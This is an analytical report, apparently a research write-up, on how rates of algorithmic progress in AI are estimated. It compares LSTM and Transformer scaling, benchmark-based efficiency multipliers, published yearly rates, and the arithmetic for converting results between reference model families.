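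Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because it uses experiments below 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude higher. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, so its training took roughly 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of 3,360× for 2023, which the two fitted lines reproduce for a Transformer run of about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM would need 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match that run, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest one they trained. Even the 29× gap, which looks measured, seems to involve some extrapolation, since the LSTM line reaches the loss used for that comparison only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP (own arithmetic).

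Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the exponents matter by changing the difference between them by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The saving, originally 3,360×, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, a factor of 74. When they kept the coefficient of the power law fixed instead, the saving ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is fairer because the second test also changes the losses inside the measured range, where the data already rule such changes out.

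The statistical intervals on the exponents are far tighter, at most ±0.001. Moving the LSTM's exponent by that much would change 3,360× only to about 2,400× or 4,700× (own arithmetic). But the intervals don't account for the possibility that the line bends or that somebody else could train a better LSTM. The estimate has already changed between versions of the paper, the first of which gave a total of 6,930× for 2012 to 2023.

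The result also depends on what counts as the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend through notable models, which reaches about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025. GPT-4, released in 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At that budget, the fitted lines give a compute saving of about 63,000× over LSTMs (own arithmetic), nearly 19 times the paper's figure for the same year.

The most serious practical doubt is whether the LSTMs were well tuned. Most of their settings came from a 2017 recipe for much smaller datasets. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM slope, getting the same improvement from compute would take an eightfold increase (own arithmetic), which is as large as the Transformer's whole measured advantage at a loss of 5.3. Another setting let the training signal reach back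 only 32 tokens in passages of 128. A longer reach might help larger LSTMs more than smaller ones, which would make the fitted LSTM line steeper as well as lower.

Gundlach and colleagues checked one obvious alternative, a two-layer LSTM, and it did worse than their one-layer version at every scale. But they acknowledge that researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and that nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. Their experience with optimizers, the procedures that update a model's parameters, gives some reason for caution. Researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was hopeless for Transformers, but with the right batch size and momentum it came within a factor of 1.67 of the standard method.

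The Transformer exponent is better supported, since another study with the same tokenizer and slightly different data found values from 0.092 to 0.106. But Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different dataset and tokenizer. An exponent measured on C4 may therefore not apply to the text that today's developers use.

Earlier research mostly found that changes in method leave exponents unchanged, but it is less relevant to this case than it seems. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found no difference between LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, but both architectures read text step by step. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several Transformer designs and hybrids of Transformers and LSTMs. Both teams measured how loss falls with more data, whereas f requires exponents for compute. The closest precedent supports Gundlach and colleagues, since Droppo and Elibol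 (2021) found a steeper exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech sounds.

"LSTM" isn't a single reference either. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a newer design descended from the LSTM, and finds that xLSTM reaches a lower training loss at equal compute. Against xLSTM, the Transformer's multiplier would be below 1. This doesn't undermine the comparison with pre-2017 LSTMs, but it means the enormous multipliers come from comparing Transformers with a particular old recipe and don't apply to recurrent networks in general.

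On balance, there is good evidence that Transformers scale better than those older LSTMs, but only weak evidence that the saving is 3,360× rather than several hundred or several tens of thousands.

### Mixture-of-experts models and data

The central example gives 0% only if the mixture-of-experts saving is the same at every level of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) disputes this. It cites one study that found a 7-fold saving over dense models at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20, and in both the saving grows with compute. The studies disagree about how fast it grows, but either would raise the result above 0%. For example, if the saving grew as C^0.1, where C is training compute, budgets that grow 4.2-fold a year would produce growth of 15% a year against dense Transformers (own arithmetic with an invented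 exponent). The example would still give 0% with a mixture-of-experts model as the reference, since any fixed recipe has a constant multiplier of 1 against itself.

Forethought also separates progress when training compute grows from progress when it stays fixed. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose training compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for one who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling times are about 7 and 13 months, respectively. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the change from LSTMs to Transformers, so a developer who already used Transformers at that scale would have seen much slower progress.

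A direct test would train the same recipes at several sizes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training language models with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They distinguish compute-dependent advances, which help mainly in large runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They calculate each advance's multiplier by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model needs to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needs.

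| Change to the model | Their classification | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

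Sanderson and colleagues see these results as support for their classification, and the compute-dependent changes do become less harmful in the larger model. But the changes classified as compute-independent lose much of their benefit, and the combined multiplier falls by almost half. Taken literally, these results mean that those changes also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the unmodified model's 3.542, so its multiplier should be at least 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports 0.964. The figures for multi-query attention have the same problem. The experiment used only two model sizes and short training runs, so it is too weak to establish how any of these savings grows with scale.

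The estimates that Sanderson and colleagues take from the literature are more suggestive. In the translation tests from the paper that introduced the Transformer, the smaller version used 23 times less compute than a comparable older system, and the larger version used 52 times less. The larger Transformer used seven times as much compute as the smaller one. On Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, that should multiply the saving by 2.1, and the saving rose 2.2-fold (own arithmetic). The agreement may be luck, because the larger Transformer was compared with an ensemble, a group of models whose combined answers took far more compute than a single model's.

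Architecture may also be the smaller part of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested many combinations of model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The experiment used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and newer model recipes 3.7-fold.

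All the model recipes in this test are Transformers, so the 3.7-fold gain doesn't include the change from LSTMs, which could still have saved a lot of compute. The gain fits well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later changes to the Transformer save little at small scale.

Patel and Han consider the gains from data and models mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute savings don't multiply. Multiplying the two separate gains would give a 44-fold saving, while the best-fitting joint rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over six years (own arithmetic). Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall between separate and combined improvements. Effects that add on a benchmark scale need not multiply when converted into compute, because the conversion depends on the shape of the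 curve.

The savings from data could grow or shrink in larger runs. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text and need much more text overall. A small, heavily filtered collection would have to be repeated many times to train them. In Patel and Han's experiments, The Pile, a large and varied collection, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, but they expect it to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales. Forethought cites a study that finds that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. A reference model trained on heavily filtered text could therefore look efficient in a small run and inefficient in a large one.

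Epoch AI thinks that both better data and scale-dependent improvements contributed to past progress. It notes that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily, because the advantage from scale-dependent improvements grows only when developers use more compute.

### From loss to capability scores

The algebra carries over to capability scores almost unchanged. If the old recipe has slope k₁ and level b₁, and the new one has slope k₂ and level b₂, a new model that used compute F has an efficiency multiplier of

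exp((b₂ − b₁)/k₁) × F^(k₂/k₁ − 1)

With equal slopes, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new slope is 25% higher, the multiplier grows as F^0.25, or by 43% a year when budgets grow 4.2-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.64 for their first period and 0.80 for their last, a 25% increase, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Meta's model families, the slope fell from 0.18 for LLaMA to 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which would shrink the multiplier by 38% a year at the same budget growth (own arithmetic throughout).

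The measured multipliers carry over to capability scores only if two models with the same loss always have the same capability score. An analyst could then match models on either loss or capability score and get the same f. This condition may roughly hold when two recipes differ only in architecture and train on the same text. It fails when the training data change, because new data can improve benchmark scores much more than they improve the loss on a fixed set of text.

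Post-training also breaks the link. Much of the recent rise in scores came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a model has to solve some of those problems before it can learn from its successes. Forethought therefore expects the compute this method saves to depend on scale, but knows of no study that measures the saving at different amounts of compute. The exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 describe loss on web text, so they don't measure it either.

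The Rosetta Stone estimates assume the same slope for all recipes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could also change the slope, so that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to test this. A good test would need at least two fixed-recipe model families from different years whose training compute overlaps over a wide range, but LLaMA and LLaMA 3.1 hardly overlap.

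## Turning multipliers into a yearly growth rate

An analyst who has chosen a reference can calculate a multiplier for any later model. To get a yearly growth rate, the analyst also has to decide which later models to follow, whether to hold the score or the compute fixed, and which years to include. Published rates of algorithmic progress are based on different choices for all of these, and some measure a different quantity.

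### Total growth and efficiency growth

The simplest series follows the models that set records. Their scores rise by 0.55 units a year in the Rosetta Stone paper, so on a reference with slope k their equivalent compute grows by a factor of exp(0.55/k) a year. The table gives this total growth factor for each reference, next to the yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues published for the same slope. The totals, the last column and the frontier row are this report's own calculations.

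| Reference | Slope k | Total equivalent compute, yearly growth | Efficiency gain a year | Total divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98× | 20× | 4.9 |
| Mean of the three Meta slopes | 0.168 | 26× | 6× | 4.4 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21× | 5× | 4.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16× | 4× | 3.9 |
| One line through pooled models | 0.22 | 12× | 2.7× | 4.5 |
| Frontier line | 0.34 | 5× | 1× | 5.0 |

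The totals are larger than the gains because they include the extra compute that developers used. With g_F again as the yearly rise in the logarithm of actual compute and g_b as the yearly rise in the level,

0.55 = k g_F + g_b

exp(0.55/k) = exp(g_F) × exp(g_b/k)

The factor exp(g_F) is the growth in actual training compute, and exp(g_b/k) is the efficiency gain. The first factor doesn't depend on the reference, so the last column should contain the same number in every row. It varies a little because the published gains are rounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, which is consistent with the values in that column.

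A yearly growth rate can describe total effective compute or only the efficiency gain, and the two are easy to confuse. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10× a year, from 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for larger investment and 3× for better algorithms (the product is 11.25, which is rounded down). Epoch AI's best guess is also 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but it covers only the efficiency gain. With fivefold yearly growth in actual compute, it would imply a total of 50× a year (own arithmetic).

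The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of reference models. With the mean slope, total growth is 8× a year before the April 2024 break in frontier scores and 60× a year after it, so the table's 26× is too high for the first period and too low for the second. The 95% interval around the overall trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a narrower range of 15× to 54× (own arithmetic).

### The most capable models or the most efficient ones

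The central estimate of the efficiency gain, 6× a year, is for the record-setting models. For the most efficient models, those with the highest level b at the time, Ho and colleagues found a central estimate of 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

The most capable models are not always the most efficient, because a company can set a capability record by using an enormous amount of compute with an ordinary recipe. A small model can also be the most efficient of its day without coming near the record. Switching from the most capable models to the most efficient ones raises the yearly gain from 5× to 8× on LLaMA's slope and from 20× to 30× on LLaMA 3.1's, but leaves it at 4× on LLaMA 2's. Because yearly gains compound, 6× a year amounts to a 216-fold saving after three years, and 9× a year to a 729-fold saving.

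The most capable models are better for estimating what leading companies gain from better recipes. The most efficient models give a closer estimate of what the best available recipe could save, but that estimate is more exposed to errors in the compute figures. If a model's training compute is underestimated, the model looks efficient and is more likely to enter the series. The 95% intervals don't reflect this risk. On LLaMA's slope, the interval is 6× to 10× for the most efficient models, narrower than the 2× to 10× for the most capable. A series of successive records can only rise, so it tends to look smooth even when the underlying data are noisy.

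Distilled models seem to explain little of the fast progress among efficient models. When Ho and colleagues put them back into the data, the gain rose from 8× to 9× on LLaMA's slope and didn't change on the other two.

### Holding the score or the compute fixed

Ho and colleagues also made direct comparisons that don't need a slope. To hold the score fixed, they took ten bands of scores, each 0.3 units wide. In each band, they fitted a line through the models that successively lowered the compute needed. The compute needed fell by between 2× and 400× a year across the bands, with a median of about 10×.

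Scores can still differ substantially within a band 0.3 units wide. At the mean family slope, a model at the top of the band needs 6 times as much compute as one at the bottom (own arithmetic). Because the method selects for low compute, it tends to pick weaker models within the band, which overstates progress. The two highest results, 400× and 300×, also come from bands that share two thirds of their range, so they are hardly independent. The median is less sensitive to these results, since it stays at 10× if either is dropped.

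To hold compute fixed, they grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a chosen amount and measured how fast the best scores in each group rose. The rises ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. These groups are narrower than the score bands, because the twofold range of compute within each group corresponds to only about 0.12 units on the mean slope. But each group has only three to ten models, and the two groups with the most compute, where the best scores rose by 1.2 units a year, have three each.

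A rise of 0.4 units at fixed compute needs a reference only when it is converted into a compute saving. That saving is 28× a year using LLaMA 3.1, 11× using the mean slope, 7× using LLaMA 2 and 6× using the pooled slope (own arithmetic).

The two medians also provide a check on the slope. If needing a tenth of the compute for the same score and gaining 0.4 units at the same compute describe the same progress, the slope is 0.4/ln 10, or 0.17. This is almost exactly the family mean of 0.168, and the calculation doesn't use any family's slope. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but a median gain of 0.3 or 0.5 units would have given a slope of 0.13 or 0.22, a span that covers about the whole disputed range (own arithmetic).

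In one example, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3, which took about as much training compute but does substantially worse on MMLU. Epoch AI converts the score difference into a compute saving using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and gets 2× to 5× a year. Although the two models took similar amounts of compute, the estimated saving still depends on using those GPT models as the reference.

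### AlexNet's accuracy as the reference

An analyst who tracks the least compute needed to reach a performance threshold uses that threshold as the reference and does not need a line through a model family.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the reference model. On the ImageNet images, their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained newer designs until each reached at least that accuracy and counted the operations this took. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet up to 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, 44 times less. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year.

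The result still depends on training details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold saving would have been 30-fold. For the newer designs, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training, which alone often increased the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

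A threshold also misses the progress that made it reachable. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and nobody knows how much compute older methods would have needed to match it, so its own advance isn't counted. Hernandez and Brown argue that such first achievements might represent a further efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. A fixed recipe avoids this problem in principle, but only by extrapolation.

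Hernandez and Brown's definition of effective compute uses an old recipe in this way. They ask how much less compute it took to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to the same capabilities. They estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase by multiplying the 25-fold reduction in compute needed up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs. This is a total, like the 26× a year above. The estimate applies a reduction measured at AlexNet's level of performance to far larger models. Hernandez and Brown call it speculative and think 25-fold is probably too low.

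They had worried that the pace would depend on the accuracy threshold, and were surprised that the doubling time was 17 months at ResNet-50's higher accuracy, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, by contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time falls about tenfold as accuracy, counting only a model's first guess, rises from 60% to 88%. The halving time is still 5.4 months at 84%, so most of the fall comes above that. In yearly terms (own arithmetic), the savings are 2.9× at 60%, 4.7× at 84% and roughly 250,000× at 88%, which is about the highest accuracy any model reached.

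Older designs can reach an easy threshold with more compute, but no realistic amount would get them to the hardest ones. A threshold close to the current record therefore makes nearly all progress look algorithmic. The method works reasonably well for thresholds between 60% and 84%, so the finding counts mainly against thresholds that only the newest models can reach.

Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred estimate, from a statistical fit to many models, is a halving time of about 9 months, or 2.5× a year. They attribute the difference from the 16-month estimate partly to AlexNet's low accuracy threshold. But AlexNet gets about 63% of images right on the first guess, and their own halving time at 60% is still only 7.7 months, so something else must also contribute to the difference. They suggest that retraining old designs with modern software may hide part of the progress.

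### Catch-up progress since 2023

Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied thresholds to language models in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, published in December 2025. He defines catch-up progress as the fall in compute needed for a capability after a developer first reaches it. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of the models that reached it first.

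Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold from 5 to 65 points, he drew a line through the models that successively set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A weighted mean, with weights he chose by judgement, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The range of 16× to 60× comes from averaging the same slopes in two ways and isn't a confidence interval.

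The higher figure, 57×, depends heavily on one threshold. At 45 points, the line begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends less than seven months later. The fitted fall is about 300-fold, which annualizes to 30,000-fold. Leaving out this threshold and keeping Scher's other weights reduces 57× to about 25×, while the median stays at 16× (own arithmetic). Epoch AI also calls the 30,000× an obviously dubious outlier and prefers the median.

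Another problem with the low thresholds is that GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, even though it scores 21.5 on this index, because earlier and weaker models lack scores or compute figures. Comparing GPT-4's compute with that of a later model that barely passes 5 therefore overstates the saving. The threshold of 20 mostly avoids this problem because GPT-4 only just passes it. The line for that threshold also covers 28 months and eight models, and its result of 8.6× a year is probably the most trustworthy in the set.

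Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the results. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted mean became 44×, and the median did not change. Shah conceded that his claim was wrong, but thought the mean had changed a lot for the removal of two data points.

Shah's objection to the spread is harder to answer. The method keeps only models that use less compute than their predecessors, so it cannot show a fall in efficiency. Even with that restriction, and using only the most reliable compute estimates, the results range from 1.2× to 19,400× a year. Shah also expects the method to overstate progress because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks or trained on their questions, and because reasoning models use compute while answering in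 place of some training compute.

Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models illustrates the last point. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took 11 times less training compute and scored higher. At that pace, the saving would be about 46× a year (own arithmetic). But in its reasoning mode the newer model produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. The extra tokens don't explain the whole gain, because the two base models, without reasoning training, are also close in capability.

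Scher includes distilled models because a developer who is catching up can normally use existing models. Ho and colleagues exclude them from their main analysis. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation can save compute for a developer who is catching up, but nobody can use it to reach a capability that no teacher model has yet.

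Shah and Scher ended up fairly close. Shah agrees that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. Taking other evidence into account, Scher settles on 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Both also made forecasts starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used to reach a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 20 times less. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 13 times less. Checking these forecasts fairly requires scores from the 2025 edition of the index, because its mix of benchmarks changes.

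### Which published rates may be compared

Differences between these rates greatly affect forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in hardware or staff. Research keeps accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The model also uses the efficiency of running AI models, so a rate for training compute is only a proxy.

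The table lists the main published rates. All except those in the last row describe efficiency gains. Some are this report's own conversions of published halving times or coefficients.

| Source | Yearly rate | Reference | Models followed | Held fixed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | AlexNet's accuracy | Least compute to match it | Score | 2012–2019 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5× | Pooled image classifiers | Typical model | Score, through a fit | From 2012 |
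| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | Pooled language models | Typical model | Loss, through a fit | 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4× | Pooled models, shared slope | Typical model | Score, through a fit | 2022–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | Pooled models, one line | Most capable | Score, through the slope | To 2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | Mean of three Meta families | Most capable | Score, through the slope | To 2025 |
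| Ho and colleagues | 9× | Mean of three Meta families | Most efficient | Score, through the slope | To 2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 10× (median) | Bands of scores | Least compute in the band | Score | To 2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 0.4 units (median) | None needed | Best scores at that compute | Compute | To 2025 |
| Scher | 16× (median) to 60× | Score thresholds | Least compute to pass | Score | 2023–2025 |
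| *From AGI to ASI* | 10× (total) | None of its own | Largest training runs | Neither | About a decade |

The cleanest comparisons are within the Rosetta Stone paper. Its 2.7× and 6× rates both follow the most capable models but use different references, while its 6× and 9× rates use the same reference but follow different models. The medians of 10× and 16× can also be compared, with some care, because both track the least compute at a given score over recent years. They use different capability scores, and Scher includes distilled models, which could account for much of the gap.

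The 3× rate for 2012 to 2023 and the 60× rate for 2023 to 2025 measure different things, so they can't show that progress accelerated twentyfold. The lower rate describes typical models and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The higher rate follows the most economical models and includes gains from later training. The 63% and 0% a year from the example with LSTMs and dense Transformers don't belong in the table either, because they describe an imagined series of models that all use the same recipe.

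*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, nevertheless gives 3× to 60× a year as a single range. It warns that developers will be able to train dangerous models with less compute than regulators monitor, possibly on small, unmonitored clusters. The fixed-score rates fit this concern best because it is about catch-up. After three years, the compute needed to train such a model differs by a factor of 8,000 between the two ends of the range (own arithmetic).

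## Restating a result on another reference and checking it

A reader who disagrees with an author's choice of reference doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis. If the result is a ratio of equivalent compute between two models, the reader can restate it using only the slopes of the two references. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### The rule for ratios

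Suppose an author used a reference with slope k₁ and found that the later model's equivalent compute is R₁ times the earlier model's. Since R₁ = exp(ΔC/k₁), the gap between the two scores must be

ΔC = k₁ ln R₁

The gap is the same whatever the reference. On a reference with slope k₂ it converts to

R₂ = exp(k₁ ln R₁ / k₂) = R₁^(k₁/k₂)

LLaMA 2 has a slope of 0.20 and LLaMA 3.1 a slope of 0.12. To restate a compute ratio from LLaMA 2 on LLaMA 3.1, we raise it to the power 0.20/0.12, or about 1.67, so 10× becomes about 46×. From LLaMA 3.1 to LLaMA 2, the exponent is 0.6, and 10× becomes about 4×.

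The conversion factor between two references depends on the size of the ratio being converted. Changing the reference from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1 multiplies a ratio of 10× by almost 5 and a ratio of 100× by more than 21.

k₁ has to be the value the author used, even if the reader thinks it is wrong. The rule needs k₁ only to recover the score gap, and any error in it cancels at that step. If the author used 0.20 for LLaMA 2 but the reader believes the true slope is 0.29, putting 0.29 into the rule would turn 10× into 260× on LLaMA 3.1 instead of 46×. If the author printed the two scores, it is safer to calculate the gap from them and leave k₁ out.

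Both slopes must also be on the same score scale, and both references must be straight lines. In a chained result, the rule must be applied to each link separately, because each link has its own k₁.

### The extra step for an efficiency multiplier

The growth of an efficiency multiplier is M = R/A, where A is the later model's actual training compute divided by the earlier model's. The rule applies to R and not to M. So the reader multiplies by A, restates the result, and divides by A again:

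M₂ = (M₁ × A)^(k₁/k₂) / A

If a multiplier grew 10-fold with LLaMA 2 as the reference while actual compute grew 5-fold, the ratio of equivalent compute is 50. With LLaMA 3.1 as the reference, that ratio becomes about 680, and dividing by 5 gives a multiplier growth of 136-fold. Applying the conversion rule directly to the 10-fold growth would give 46-fold, which is too low by a factor of almost three. This shortcut works only if the two models used the same amount of compute.

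The yearly gains that Ho and colleagues published allow a rough test of the restatement. They found a gain of 4× a year with LLaMA 2 as the reference. With actual compute growing about fivefold a year, this becomes about 30× on LLaMA 3.1, compared with the 20× they published. Leaving out the growth in actual compute would give 10×. Rounding in the slopes and in the 4× is enough to explain the difference between 30× and 20×. The test checks only the arithmetic, since both published gains come from the same scores.

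The multiplier of a single model takes one more piece of information, because the levels of the two references no longer cancel. The reader needs the amount of compute F* at which the two lines cross. If E₁ is the model's equivalent compute on the first reference, then on the second it is

E₂ = F* × (E₁/F*)^(k₁/k₂)

The lines for LLaMA and LLaMA 3.1 cross at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the LLaMA recipe would need about 180 times that to match GPT-5. Raising 180 to the power 1.5, the ratio of the two slopes (0.18 / 0.12), gives the corresponding multiple for LLaMA 3.1. The LLaMA 3.1 recipe would therefore need about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the 8 × 10^28 calculated directly from its line. Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-5's actual compute is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5's multiplier is about 100 relative to LLaMA and well over 1,000 relative to LLaMA 3.1.

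### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 stands at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. The fitted slopes are in the units of the Rosetta Stone paper, each worth about 23.8 index points, so the 17-point gap has to go into those units first. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1.81 in the paper and 130 on the index, the mapping is

paper score = 1.81 + (index score − 130)/23.8

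On this mapping Astra would score 3.36 in the paper's units, 0.714 above GPT-5.

Fifteen other models appear both in the paper's list of notable models and in Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025. The mapping predicts their index scores with a median error of about 0.75 points and a largest error of 2.4 points, for Claude Opus 4, which is accurate enough for a gap of 17 points. But these models all score between 119 and 147, so the comparison doesn't cover Astra or most of the LLaMA models that the slopes come from.

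The table shows the gap converted into training compute on each reference. Lee gives Astra a score of 166 instead of 167, so the last column repeats the conversion for a gap of 16 points.

| Reference | Slope k | Slope in index points | 17 points | 17 points, slope 20% higher or lower | 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 380× | 140× or 1,700× | 270× |
| Mean of the three Meta slopes | 0.168 | 4.0 | 70× | 35× or 200× | 55× |
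| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.3 | 53× | 27× or 140× | 42× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 36× | 20× or 87× | 29× |
| One line through pooled models | 0.22 | 5.2 | 26× | 15× or 58× | 21× |
| Frontier line | 0.34 | 8.1 | 8× | 6× or 14× | 7× |

If the true slope is 20% higher than the one in use, R becomes R^(1/1.2), and if it is 20% lower, R becomes R^(1/0.8). On the mean slope, 70× falls by half in the first case and almost triples in the second. Applying the 20% directly to the result would give a range of 56× to 84×, which is far too narrow. The same percentage error in the slope also produces a wider range when the result is larger. The top of the range is 12 times the bottom on LLaMA 3.1 and 2.4 times the bottom on the frontier line.

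Twenty percent is not pessimistic. The published 95% interval for the pooled slope, 0.19 to 0.24, is somewhat narrower and gives 20× to 43×. But that interval omits the bias from fitting one line to all the models, and the family slopes are estimated from far fewer models.

### Four weaknesses of the example

The biggest problem is that the 17-point gap comes from the public index, while the slopes come from the paper. LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 implies that scores rise by 11 index points across the family's tenfold range of compute. In the table up to December 2025, they rise by 19, from 94.5 for the smallest model to 113.6 for the largest. A line fitted to each family's scores in that table has a slope of 6.8 index points for LLaMA, 7.0 for LLaMA 2 and 3.1 for LLaMA 3.1. With these slopes, the gap converts to 12×, 11× and 230×, instead of the 53×, 36× and 380× obtained with the paper's slopes.

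So for two of the three families, taking the slope from the index instead of the paper changes the answer more than switching between those two families does. It's unclear which slopes are better. The small models' index scores are very uncertain (the interval for the smallest LLaMA 2 model runs from 68 to 103), and a difference of a few points at the bottom of a family changes its slope. But a gap and a slope from the same edition are at least on the same scale, and we can't be sure that a mapping tested only above 119 achieves this for models that score in the nineties.

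The index also differs between editions. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models are added. The change to a Bayesian model that Barry describes is a larger break. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that scores also depend on how the analyst treats perfect benchmark results. This matters more as models improve, and recent frontier models are the ones with perfect results. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect result would imply unlimited capability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower value. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, using 99.9% instead of 99% adds about 11 index points on that benchmark alone. Results on other benchmarks would offset much of this in the overall score, but on the mean slope even 2 points change the equivalent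 compute by a factor of 1.6.

Every family also scores far below GPT-5 and Astra. Astra is 39 points above the best LLaMA 3.1 model and 58 above the best model of the first LLaMA family. Extrapolating the LLaMA 3.1 line suggests that its recipe would need about 3 × 10^31 FLOP to match Astra, about 800,000 times the compute of its largest run. The ratio between GPT-5 and Astra depends on the slope between 150 and 167, where none of these families has a model. If the lines flatten at higher scores, all the family figures are too low.

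Finally, calculating Astra's efficiency multiplier requires an estimate of its training compute. Without one, each ratio in the table still gives a break-even point, which is the increase in training compute from GPT-5 to Astra at which efficiency would be unchanged. With LLaMA 2 as the reference, that point is a 36-fold increase, and any smaller increase would mean that efficiency improved. If compute rose tenfold (an invented figure), the multiplier would have grown 38-fold on LLaMA 3.1 and 3.6-fold on LLaMA 2, but fallen by about a fifth on the frontier line.

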